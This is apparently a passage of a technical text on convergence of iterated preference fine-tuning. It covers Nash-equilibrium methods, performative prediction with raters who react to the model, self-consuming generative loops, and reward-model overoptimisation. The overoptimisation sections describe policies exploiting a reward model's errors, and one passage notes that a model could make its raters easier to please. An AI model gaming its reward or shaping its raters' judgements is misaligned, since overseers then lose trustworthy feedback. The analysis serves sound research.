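$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Against a fixed opponent, this is the usual penalised objective with the average win rate as the reward, so each opponent has exactly one best response.

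Suppose π₁ and π₂ form an equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so the players could swap policies and still be in equilibrium. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the players can also each take their policy from a different equilibrium and still be in equilibrium, so π₁ against itself is an equilibrium too. Both π₁ and π₂ are then best responses to π₁, and since there is only one best response, they must be the same policy. The same argument rules out a second equilibrium. Without the penalty, there can be more than one equilibrium. For example, if people had no preference between any two responses, every policy would be an equilibrium.

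With the penalty, the equilibrium policy is the best response to itself, so it is the fixed point of on-policy IPO with a fixed reference policy. For the run that kept switching between A, B and C at β = 0.1, the only fixed point was the uniform policy. The run did not converge to it because each round jumped to the exact best response to the previous policy.

### A game with two numbers

In the simplest example, one player chooses a number *x* to make *xy* small while the other chooses *y* to make it large. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to explain why training two competing networks is often unstable.

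Suppose both players take gradient steps of size *s* = 0.1 at the same time, starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. The first step leads to (1, 0.1), slightly further from the equilibrium, because it is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium. Extragradient treats (1, 0.1) as a trial point and uses the gradient there to take the real step from (1, 0). That gradient also lowers *x*, so the real step leads to (0.99, 0.1), slightly closer to the equilibrium than the start.

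Each simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + *s*², and each extragradient step multiplies it by 1 − *s*² + *s*⁴. Over 1,000 steps, simultaneous steps increase the distance about 145-fold, while extragradient steps reduce it to about 0.7% of its original value. Smaller simultaneous steps only delay the divergence. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that simultaneous steps diverge at any constant step size in all games of this bilinear type. If the players take turns, they stay at a bounded distance but never converge. The players can't take turns in self-play, because one model is both players and both sides change at once.

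A penalty can also stabilise the game. If each player has a penalty of *b*/2 times the square of its own number, the equilibrium stays at zero, but simultaneous steps of size 0.1 converge only when *b* is above about 0.05. With a weaker penalty, the equilibrium is still unique, but the steps do not reach it.

### One model or an average of many

Many update rules converge only on average. The current policy keeps circling the equilibrium, but a mixture of all the policies so far approaches it. In the *xy* game with turn-taking, the average position after 1,000 steps is at most about 2% as far from zero as the starting point. Averaging doesn't make simultaneous steps converge, and their average position after 1,000 steps is about 1.4 times as far from zero as the starting point.

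To use such a guarantee with language models, developers would have to store every version and pick one at random for each response. Munos and colleagues think this would take too much memory. Averaging the versions' weights gives one model, but its response probabilities generally differ from the mixture's. *Average-iterate* convergence therefore doesn't give developers one model to release. Two teams could have the same average but release models at opposite points of the cycle. *Last-iterate* convergence means that the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

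Recent methods still differ on this. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) returns the averaged policy and proves its guarantee for that policy. It uses an optimistic gradient method, which replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This has a similar effect to extragradient's trial step without computing a second gradient.

The corresponding rule for probabilities is optimistic multiplicative weights. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) proves that the rule's current policy converges in smooth convex-concave games if the step size is constant and small enough. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove exponential convergence after an initial phase for preference games without a penalty. They assume that some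 equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This is true of rock-paper-scissors, but almost certainly not when the possible responses include gibberish.

Munos and colleagues' own rule, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. For a tabular policy, they prove that after *T* steps the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(*T* + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps.

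### Extragradient preference optimisation

In the penalised preference game, a mirror descent step of size *s* changes the logits θ to

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-s\beta)\,\theta_t + s\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + s\,w_{\pi_t}$$

where *w*_π holds each response's average win rate against responses sampled from π. At *s* = 1/β, this is a full round of on-policy IPO with a fixed reference policy. A smaller *s* is equivalent to a round with a larger penalty strength, 1/*s*, and a partly refreshed reference policy, with α = 1 − *s*β. Developers can therefore aim for the same equilibrium more cautiously.

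Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, add a trial step:

$$\theta_{t+1/2} = (1-s\beta)\,\theta_t + s\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + s\,w_{\pi_t}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = (1-s\beta)\,\theta_t + s\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + s\,w_{\pi_{t+1/2}}$$

The real step starts from the original logits but uses win rates against the trial policy. For a tabular policy with *n* possible responses and *s* at most 1/(β + 2*n* + 1), they prove that

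$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T) \;\le\; (1-s\beta)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0) + \frac{4\sigma^2\log(3n)}{\beta}$$

where σ measures the noise in the estimated win rates. With exact win rates, the current policy converges exponentially from any start.

The speed depends heavily on the number of responses, *n*. With β = 0.1 and the largest permitted step, the bound halves every 49 steps for three responses and about every 14 million steps for a million. Noise also affects the bound. With three responses and σ = 0.1, the last term is 0.88, about the divergence between the uniform policy and one that gives a single response 89% probability.

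### The proximal-point method

A proximal-point step adds a second KL penalty for moving away from the current policy, then moves to the equilibrium of the resulting game. The new policy is therefore a best response to itself in that game, whereas in mirror descent it is a response to the previous policy. In the *xy* game, proximal-point steps converge at any step size. Finding each new equilibrium can be as hard as solving the original game, so practical methods approximate it. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) describes extragradient and optimistic gradient as approximations to the proximal-point step when the step size is small.

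The table compares all three rules on the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, in which people choose the usual winner 80% of the time and the reference policy is uniform. It gives the factor by which one step multiplies a small deviation from the uniform policy, so a value above 1 means the policy moves away from the equilibrium. For the proximal-point method, a step size of *s* means an extra penalty of strength 1/*s*.

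| Rule | β = 0.1, *s* = 1 | β = 0.01, *s* = 1 | β = 0.1, *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | 0.92 | 1.005 | 1.73 |
| Extragradient | 0.88 | 0.98 | 3.00 |
| Proximal point | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

In the last column, which uses the step size of a full IPO round, extragradient does worse than mirror descent because the trial step overshoots so far that its win rates are misleading. At β = 0.1, shorter steps stop the cycling without a trial step. Extragradient has a clear advantage in the middle column, where the penalty is too weak to stabilise mirror descent.

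Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, extend this analysis from response probabilities to weights. They first study self-play policy gradient, which matches online IPO apart from scaling and clipping of large values. Its last iterate converges if β*m* ≥ *G*², where *m* is the constant in a PL condition and *G* bounds how fast the policy changes with the weights. They don't know whether the condition is necessary for convergence or only for their proof.

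Adding the proximal penalty removes the condition, because each inner game has a stronger total penalty. If the proximal penalty is as strong as β, the bound on the divergence falls by a third with each outer step, down to a floor set by how accurately training solves the inner games. The result covers tabular policies and some others in which every change of weights alters the response probabilities. It generally doesn't cover real networks, because they have redundant weights.

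### Language model experiments

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 billion weights on a safety dataset for ten epochs. Another fine-tuned Gemma model provided the preferences and judged the results. For each method, they kept the two checkpoints that did best against the reference policy, and the table shows the better of the two.

| Rule | Win rate against reference policy |
|---|---|
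| EGPO | 77.4% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% |
| Online mirror descent | 72.8% |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | 71.9% |

EGPO won only 50.6–53.1% of direct comparisons with magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), another method with a last-iterate guarantee. MPO beat Nash-MD directly despite having a lower win rate against the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of non-transitive preferences, but the three policies don't form a cycle, since both trained models beat the reference policy. EGPO's best checkpoints came from epochs 5 and 8, so the experiment doesn't show that its final policy was the best.

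Tiapkin and colleagues tested a practical version of their method, Nash Prox, which penalises the model for diverging from a moving average of its past weights. In an artificial game with a neural network policy, it did better than EGPO, whose two-step update did not stabilise training. They then trained Gemma 3 models with 4 billion weights, using LoRA, and had a larger Gemma model compare the responses. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons with the SFT model, 56.3% with online IPO and 53.4% with online DPO. They left out EGPO and Nash-MD because the available implementations were too slow, so the language model results don't compare the extragradient and proximal approaches.

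Online DPO diverged in the artificial game but beat online IPO 52.8% of the time in the language model experiment. Cycles may therefore have had little influence on the language model results. Neither experiment measured how far the trained policies were from the equilibrium or whether repeated runs ended at the same policy.

### A Markov chain that reaches the same point

Koriyama and Liang compare Nash iteration, which repeatedly jumps to the best response to the current policy, with a Markov chain, a process in which each response depends only on the one before. Starting from a response *k*, the chain draws a new response *y* with probability proportional to

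$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ k) - \tfrac12}{\beta}\right)$$

One round applies this rule to every response that the current policy might give. Nash iteration averages the win rates over opponents before taking the exponential, while the chain takes the exponential for each opponent and then averages the resulting probabilities.

The comparison depends on how much of the preference pattern a reward function cannot explain. To measure this, Koriyama and Liang divide each preference's distance from ½ by β, fit the results as closely as possible with a difference between two scores, and take the largest remaining error. When this error is small, both methods have the same first-order dynamics. Their first round gives approximately the penalised optimum for a reward based on average win rates against the reference policy. The second round adds the main correction for cyclic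 preferences, and later rounds change only smaller terms. A team that stops after two rounds would therefore get nearly the same policy from either method.

Koriyama and Liang prove that Nash iteration converges when the error is below 1, and that the chain converges however large the error is. Strong preferences can meet the condition for Nash iteration as long as a reward function explains most of them. However, a small β increases the error from even mild cycles. At β = 0.1, a rock-paper-scissors cycle has an error of 0.1 with 51% majorities and 3 with 80% majorities. Apart from the proofs, their only evidence is a small simulation with 20 responses. Using the chain with a language model would require a second model that can improve an existing response.

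With 80% majorities and β = 0.1, the uniform policy is the only fixed point of both methods. Near it, each round of Nash iteration multiplies a deviation by 1.73, while each round of the chain shrinks it by about 7%. So only the chain reaches the uniform policy, even though both methods use the same preferences and penalty.

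## What if the feedback changes as the model changes?

The convergence results so far assume that people's preferences stay fixed while the model changes. Real feedback can change between rounds for three reasons. Raters may see different responses, because a new version of the model wrote them. Their standards may change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as new guidelines, new staff or a shift in public opinion. Or the model may change their standards itself, for example if raters tire of a phrase it uses often, or come to expect it.

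Training on new responses doesn't always change the target. It stays the same in on-policy DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences and a fixed reference policy. Under IPO the target changes with the policy, but the same policy always leads to the same next target, so a fixed point can still exist. If raters' standards change for outside reasons, the target moves regardless of the model, and training can only follow it. If the model influences the raters, a fixed point is a model that suits the raters as they are after its influence.

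Developers could tell these cases apart by asking people to judge old comparisons again. If the new judgements match the old ones, only the responses have changed. If they differ, developers can ask people who have never used the model to judge the same pairs. If those people's judgements differ from the old ones by the same amount, that would point to a cause other than using the model.

### Standards that change on their own

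Meta's staff changed the feedback when they corrected their annotation guidelines during the series of chat models described earlier. How quickly a policy follows such a change depends on the reference policy. Suppose two responses, A and B, start with equal probability and β = 1. Raters favour A by a reward gap of 1 for five rounds, then favour B by the same amount. The table gives A's probability after exact rounds.

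| Reference policy | After round 5 | After round 6 | After round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| Half refreshed (α = 0.5) | 87% | 49% | 27% |
| Replaced each round | 99.3% | 98.2% | 95% |

With full replacement, each new round only cancels one old round, so the policy needs five rounds just to return to 50%.

These figures assume exact optimisation. When raters' standards reverse, the newly preferred response is often one the model rarely produces, which slows policy gradient far more than natural gradient. Two teams with the same raters but different optimisers could therefore lag behind the same changes in preference by different amounts.

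### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that influence the data they are meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate because its model estimates a high risk of default, and the high rate makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows when the bank deploys a model with weights θ, and compare two ways of retraining:

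$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - s\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Repeated risk minimisation, on the left, finds the exact best model for the latest data before deploying again. Repeated gradient descent takes one step of size *s* before collecting new data. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model.

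Their main theorem uses three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the weights change. It measures the change in data by the earth mover's distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity constant γ is the least curvature of the loss. The smoothness constant *L* limits how fast the gradient changes with either the weights or the data. If *G* denotes one round of full retraining, then

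$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

Larger changes in the data can move the minimum further, while stronger curvature limits that movement. If ε is below γ/*L*, the retraining map is a contraction, so exactly one stable point exists and retraining converges to it geometrically from any starting point.

### An example with one weight

Let the loss be (θ − *z*)²/2, and let the data *z* have mean 1 + εθ. We can think of θ as the warmth of the model's tone and *z* as the warmth that raters ask for, both relative to a neutral level. If ε is positive, raters get used to warmth and ask for more, and if ε is negative, they tire of warmth and ask for less. Here γ and *L* are both 1, so the theorem covers any ε between −1 and 1. The only stable point is 1/(1 − ε).

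Full retraining sets θ to the latest mean, which multiplies the distance from the stable point by ε. A gradient step multiplies it by 1 − *s*(1 − ε). In the table, θ starts at 0 and *s* = 0.5.

| Round | ε = −1.2, full retraining | ε = −1.2, gradient steps | ε = 1.2, full retraining | ε = 1.2, gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.455 | 3.64 | 1.66 |
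| 5 | 1.59 | 0.4545 | 7.44 | 3.05 |
| Stable point | 0.4545 | 0.4545 | −5 | −5 |

At ε = −1.2, full retraining overshoots the stable point by more each time, while gradient steps converge if the step size is below about 0.91. At ε = 1.2, both methods move away from the stable point, and smaller steps only slow this down.

A round of fine-tuning usually lies between these two extremes, because it takes many gradient steps on the same data. With ε = −1.2 and steps of 0.1, the process converges with up to 22 steps per round and diverges with 23 or more. With six steps, a single round gets very close to the stable point. Training for longer on each batch of feedback can therefore stop the rounds from converging, even with the same raters and the same loss.

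Perdomo and colleagues' own theorem for gradient descent sets a stricter limit because it has to cover reactions in every direction. With γ = *L* = 1, it requires ε to be below 1/(2 + 3*s*), which is always less than ½.

This example also describes a simple case of preference fine-tuning. Take two responses, a uniform fixed reference policy and exact rounds, and let ℓ be the log-odds of A over B. If raters' reward gap in favour of A is *g* + ρℓ, where ρ measures how they react to the policy, then

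$$\ell_{t+1} = \frac{g + \rho\,\ell_t}{\beta}$$

With *g* = β = 0.1, this is the one-weight example with ε = ρ/β. The divergent case ε = −1.2 corresponds to ρ = −0.12. In that case, as A's share of responses rises from 50% to 73%, the proportion of raters who prefer A falls from 52.5% to 49.5%. This three-point change stops full rounds from converging, because a small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in policy. In reality the reaction would level off as one response took over, so the policy would swing between limits instead of diverging. Shorter mirror descent steps would restore convergence, as they did for the rock-paper-scissors preferences in the previous section.

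### Weaker curvature, sudden reactions and the optimum

On fixed data, a convex loss is enough to guarantee that training can reach the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues show that convexity is not enough when the data change in response to the model. In their counterexample, the loss is *y*θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ sets *y* to εθ. For any positive ε, full retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever unless it starts at 0. Small gradient steps converge to the stable point at 0, so here too the update rule determines whether training reaches it.

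The DPO loss has the same weakness because it isn't strongly convex without an added penalty. Perdomo and colleagues recommend a quadratic penalty for such losses. The weaker the penalty, the less the raters' feedback can change in response to the model before the guarantee fails.

If raters' feedback changes abruptly as the model changes, there may be no stable point. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and the loss is (*z* − θ)², where *z* is the value raters ask for. They ask for 1 if θ is below ½ and for 0 otherwise. They never ask for the current θ, so full retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

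Even when retraining does settle, the stable model need not be the best one to deploy. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on its own data, taking into account how deploying it changes those data. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, a model predicts a coin flip from a feature *X* that is either 1 or −1. It gives heads a probability of ½ + θ*X*, but the true probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2:

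| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when *X* = 1 | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's predicted probabilities are less accurate, but they bias the coin towards one side, which makes it easier to predict. The equivalent for a language model would be to make its raters easier to please. Ordinary retraining does not account for this effect and targets the stable point. For strongly convex losses, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal points are at most 2*L*_z ε/γ apart, where *L*_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

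### Neural networks

Requiring the loss to be strongly convex in the weights rules out neural networks. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this condition by assuming that people react to a model's predictions and not to its weights. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is for any network.

In exchange, they need a stricter condition on the data. They measure changes in the data by the χ² divergence, which becomes infinite if a new model leads to inputs that had zero probability before. They also need a constant *C* that in effect limits how much rarer any input can become than it was at the start. If *M* is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction, retraining converges when

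$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma} < 1$$

The limit is a unique set of predictions, which different weights may produce. The proof requires a convex class of models, meaning that the average of any two models' predictions is also the prediction of some model in the class. Networks of a fixed size don't generally form such a class, but Mofakhami and colleagues prove that retraining them with squared error gets close to a unique ideal predictor if the left side of the condition is below ½. How close it gets depends on how well the network can approximate that predictor.

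They tested this on simulated loan applications, using a network with six hidden units. Applicants the model rejected replaced some of their details at random. Retraining converged when this reaction was weak enough for the theorem to apply. For stronger reactions, the theorem doesn't establish whether retraining converges or diverges.

For preference fine-tuning, the natural choice of prediction is the margin. IPO's squared loss has constant curvature in the margin, but DPO's loss does not. At β = 0.1, DPO's curvature is about 38 times smaller at a margin of 50 than at zero, so the theorem could apply only if the margins stayed bounded. The constant *C* is a bigger problem. In the GPT-2 run described earlier, the average log-probability of rejected responses fell by 178 during training. If the raters were comparing responses from that model, some inputs would become rarer by a factor of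 around *e*^178, and the condition would hold only if the raters barely reacted.

### Keeping data from earlier rounds

Developers can also make the rounds more stable by training on old and new data together. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, refine Mofakhami and colleagues' condition to √ε *M*/γ < 1 and prove that full retraining on only the latest data can fail beyond it. They also prove that training on an equal mixture of data from the last two rounds converges for values of √ε *M*/γ up to 2/√3 (about 1.155) when *C* is close to 1. Mixing rounds doesn't change which models are stable.

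The gain is larger in the one-weight example. Averaging two rounds makes full retraining converge for any ε between −2 and 1, including −1.2, and using every past round extends the range to all values below 1. Old data can therefore correct overreaction, but they only slow divergence when ε is above 1. At ε = 1.2 neither method converges, although with all past data the total number of rounds must grow 32-fold for the distance from the stable point to double.

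Plain retraining guarantees that the error is multiplied by at most ε*L*/γ each round, and reusing past rounds can at best halve that factor. Khorsandi and colleagues show this by constructing a problem, under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions, in which no weighting of past rounds achieves a factor below ε*L*/(2γ). In a loan simulation averaged over 500 runs, using two rounds instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that followed each deployment. Adding more rounds brought smaller and smaller gains.

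Old data can hurt when raters' standards change for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose what raters want rises by 0.1 every round. A model trained on the latest round is 0.1 behind when developers deploy it, and one trained on the last two rounds is 0.15 behind. After 20 rounds, a model trained on all of them is just over 1 behind. Meta's team trained its reward models on all the preference data it had gathered so far, and the iterated RLHF experiment in the next section also pools data across rounds. Whether pooling helps depends partly on why the raters' judgements changed.

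### A stable mixture of models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the conditions on how people react by changing what counts as a solution. The developers deploy a mixture of several models, picking one at random each time, instead of a single model. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

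Their theorem applies to any no-regret algorithm. Regret is the total loss of the models the algorithm deployed, minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*. For a bounded loss, an equal mixture of all *T* models is stable up to an average error of regret/*T*. Each model's sample is a fair draw from the data that model produces, so sampling errors cancel on average and only the regret remains.

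Gradient descent on a convex loss has no regret if its steps shrink at the right rate, and the error is then at most 3*GD*/(2√*T*), where *G* bounds the gradient and *D* is the width of the allowed set of weights. Retraining on all past data also has no regret if the loss is strongly convex. In the example where raters always want the opposite, this retraining approaches the optimum of ½, even though no single stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo also cite a 2026 proof that, once ε*L*/γ exceeds 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

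However, there can be more than one stable mixture. If θ in the one-weight example must stay between −10 and 10 and ε = 1.2, gradient descent from zero climbs to 10 and stops there. Raters then ask for 13, but 10 is the closest the model can get, so 10 is stable. The points −10 and −5 are also stable, and gradient descent from any start below −5 ends at −10. Stability in the theorem's sense therefore includes a runaway process that has stopped only because it reached a limit.

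A mixture also needs the extra storage described in the previous section. Farina and Perdomo's corollaries for gradient descent and retraining apply only to convex losses, so they don't show that AdamW or Muon has no regret when training a neural network.

### Retraining on the outputs that people choose

Some feedback affects training without a preference loss. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these chosen images, and developers can use it to train later models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when each new model learns to imitate the outputs people selected from the previous one.

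They assume that a person sees *K* outputs and chooses one with probability proportional to *e*^*r*, where *r* is that output's fixed reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options. As *K* grows, the effect of one round approaches multiplying every output's probability by *e*^*r* and rescaling. In this limit, the model after *t* rounds is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/*t* and the original model as the reference policy, although nobody has trained a reward model or computed a penalty.

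For any *K* of at least 2, the model converges to the original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, if the original model gives those outputs some probability. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the limit is (0.75, 0.25, 0), the same endpoint as exact natural gradient without a penalty. The model converges more slowly when people choose between two outputs than when they choose from very many. After one round, C has a probability of 12.6% with two outputs and 8.4% with very many.

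Developers can prevent this loss of variety by keeping original data in every round. If half of each training set comes from the original distribution, no output can fall below half its original probability. With large *K*, the three-response example then settles at about (0.656, 0.219, 0.125), so the model still produces C. Ferbach and colleagues prove that including some original data in every round keeps the model within a bounded KL divergence of the original distribution. They also prove that the average of *e*^*r* then stays above its starting value if the loop starts from the original distribution.

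These results assume that people select according to their real preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Wei and Zhang, which found that malicious selection can systematically misalign a model and that real data make training more robust. By a simple calculation, if honest users prefer A to B 73% of the time and attackers always choose B, the model could start to shift towards B once attackers make up about 32% of users. If honest users prefer A only 55% of the time, about 9% is enough.

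### When preferences follow the model

The basic theory of performative prediction also assumes that people have no memory. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the environment reacting to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Raters who have spent months with earlier versions of the model probably don't react this way.

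Raters' memory can make retraining more stable. Suppose the raters in the one-weight example adjust slowly, so that what they ask for moves only a fraction *b* of the way towards 1 + εθ each round. Full retraining then follows exactly the same path as gradient steps of size *b* with memoryless raters. Slow adjustment stops the overshooting at ε = −1.2, but at ε = 1.2 θ still grows without limit, only more slowly.

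Wei and colleagues include memory by carrying users' preferences over from one round to the next. They describe each output by a list of features and users' preferences by weights on those features. In each round, users select outputs, the next model learns from the selection, and the preferences move partway towards the new model's average features. If training uses only selected outputs, any output can be an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and users' preferences match it. An output with a large enough initial advantage takes over. If enough original data enter each round, the model and its users have a single joint equilibrium, which they reach from any starting point.

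The proofs cover much narrower cases than this summary suggests. If all outputs have completely different features, the takeover theorem applies only when the winner starts with more than 87.5% of the probability. The uniqueness theorem limits the share of selected outputs in the training data, and the limit is lower when users choose more decisively. At a sharpness of 1, the limit is about 0.3%. At the sharpness of 5 that Wei and colleagues used in their experiments, it is about one part in ten billion.

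The main experiments used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 images, a simulated user selected 5,000, and the generator trained on the selection. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, their share of the images rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When the user initially preferred cats, the generator moved towards cats instead. When 90% of the training data was original, the ten classes stayed close to equal in both runs.

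These results are consistent with the theory but are a weak test of its new part. Preferences moved by only 1% per round, so over 20 rounds they could cover at most 18% of the distance towards the model's output. A user with a fixed preference for aeroplanes would also have produced a model that generates almost nothing but aeroplanes. When 90% of the data are evenly divided between ten classes, each class makes up at least 9% of the training set, so two runs have little room to differ.

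The composition of the original data had a visible effect when there was less of it. When half the training set was original and evenly divided among the classes, four classes the researchers wanted to protect ended at 5.9–7.7%. When only a third was original but contained more of those classes, all four stayed above the target of 8%. So the developers' choice of data helps determine the equilibrium, even if every starting point leads to the same one.

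For language models, Wei and colleagues cite studies in which AI assistance changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing, and biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions. These studies show that models can influence their users, but to tell whether repeated fine-tuning would settle, developers would also need to know how far raters' preferences move when the policy changes by a given amount. In the two-response example, exact rounds converge only if that reaction, ρ, is smaller in magnitude than β, which is often 0.1 or less.

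## How does overfitting to the feedback carry over from round to round?

Even if raters never change their minds, a model can overfit to their limited number of judgements. Training then raises the learned reward by exploiting its mistakes, a problem called overoptimisation. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the learned reward almost always keeps rising during training, while the true reward rises for a while and then often falls.

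Developers therefore usually want a policy from earlier in the run than the one training on a learned reward would converge to. Two optimisers can pass through different policies before converging to the same one.

### A reward model with one mistake

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.9% and a faulty answer 0.1%, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −2. Labellers have hardly ever seen the faulty answer, and the reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 2 but scores the other two correctly. The table shows the exact optimum of the penalised objective as the penalty weakens.

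| 1/β | Learned reward | True reward | Probability of the faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 1.22 | −0.06 | 32% |
| 6 | 1.80 | −1.40 | 80% |

An unpenalised run of exact natural gradient passes through these same policies in the same order, so its true reward peaks at about 0.40. Exact policy gradient also ends with all the probability on the faulty answer, but only after a very long time. It moves the logits of common responses faster, so it first makes the good answer almost certain, and its true reward exceeds 0.99 before it starts to fall.

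If developers could see the true reward and stopped each run at its best point, the two rules would therefore leave them with very different models, even though both have the same final optimum. Policy gradient does better here because it is slow to make rare responses more likely, and the reward model wrongly favours a response that was rare at the start. This slowness would be a drawback if the rare response really were the best one.

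### The 2022 scaling law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score rises and falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights took the place of the raters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of them. They then trained GPT-3 policies against the proxies with PPO and followed the gold score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score follows

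$$R(d) = d\,(c_1 - c_2 \log d)$$

The coefficients *c*₁ and *c*₂ are α and β in the paper, renamed here because β is the penalty strength. Roughly, *c*₁ describes the early gain and *c*₂ the damage from overoptimisation. Larger proxies had a smaller *c*₂, while *c*₁ hardly changed. The score peaks at *d* = exp(*c*₁/*c*₂ − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value of *d*.

Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. With illustrative values of *c*₁ = 0.3 and *c*₂ = 0.1, the peak is 0.74, at *d* = 7.4. If one optimiser gets there in 500 steps and another in 1,000, the faster one leads by 0.74 to 0.63 at step 500, but by step 1,000 it has dropped to 0.45 and the slower one has reached 0.74. Even if both optimisers follow the same path, which one looks better depends on when the researchers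 stop training.

Stopping both runs at the same KL divergence doesn't make the comparison fair either. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of only 5.9, and PPO needed a far larger one to produce the same improvement or overoptimisation. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores were much more similar, although PPO's peaked higher. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods.

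A KL penalty worked like early stopping in their runs. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model the score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### What the law predicts for several rounds

Now suppose developers divide the distance *d* equally between *k* rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback in each. Gao and colleagues assume that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes *R*(*d*/*k*), which gives

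$$R_k(d) = k\,R(d/k) = d\,(c_1 - c_2\log d + c_2 \log k)$$

Compared with one round covering the same distance, the true score rises by *c*₂ *d* log *k*. With the illustrative coefficients:

| Total distance *d* | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 0.74 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 14.8 | 0.45 | 1.48 | 2.50 |
| 29.6 | −1.14 | 0.91 | 2.96 |

The best score in *k* rounds is *k* times the best score in one round. So if every round stops at its peak, the formula predicts that the gains never shrink. Losses add up the same way. A round that overshoots to a distance of 25 loses 0.55, so four such rounds lose about 2.2.

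Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, because the one-round law has an infinite slope at zero and so can't hold for very short rounds. They did not test either assumption. The first is doubtful, since a model that has already improved a lot presumably has less left to gain.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

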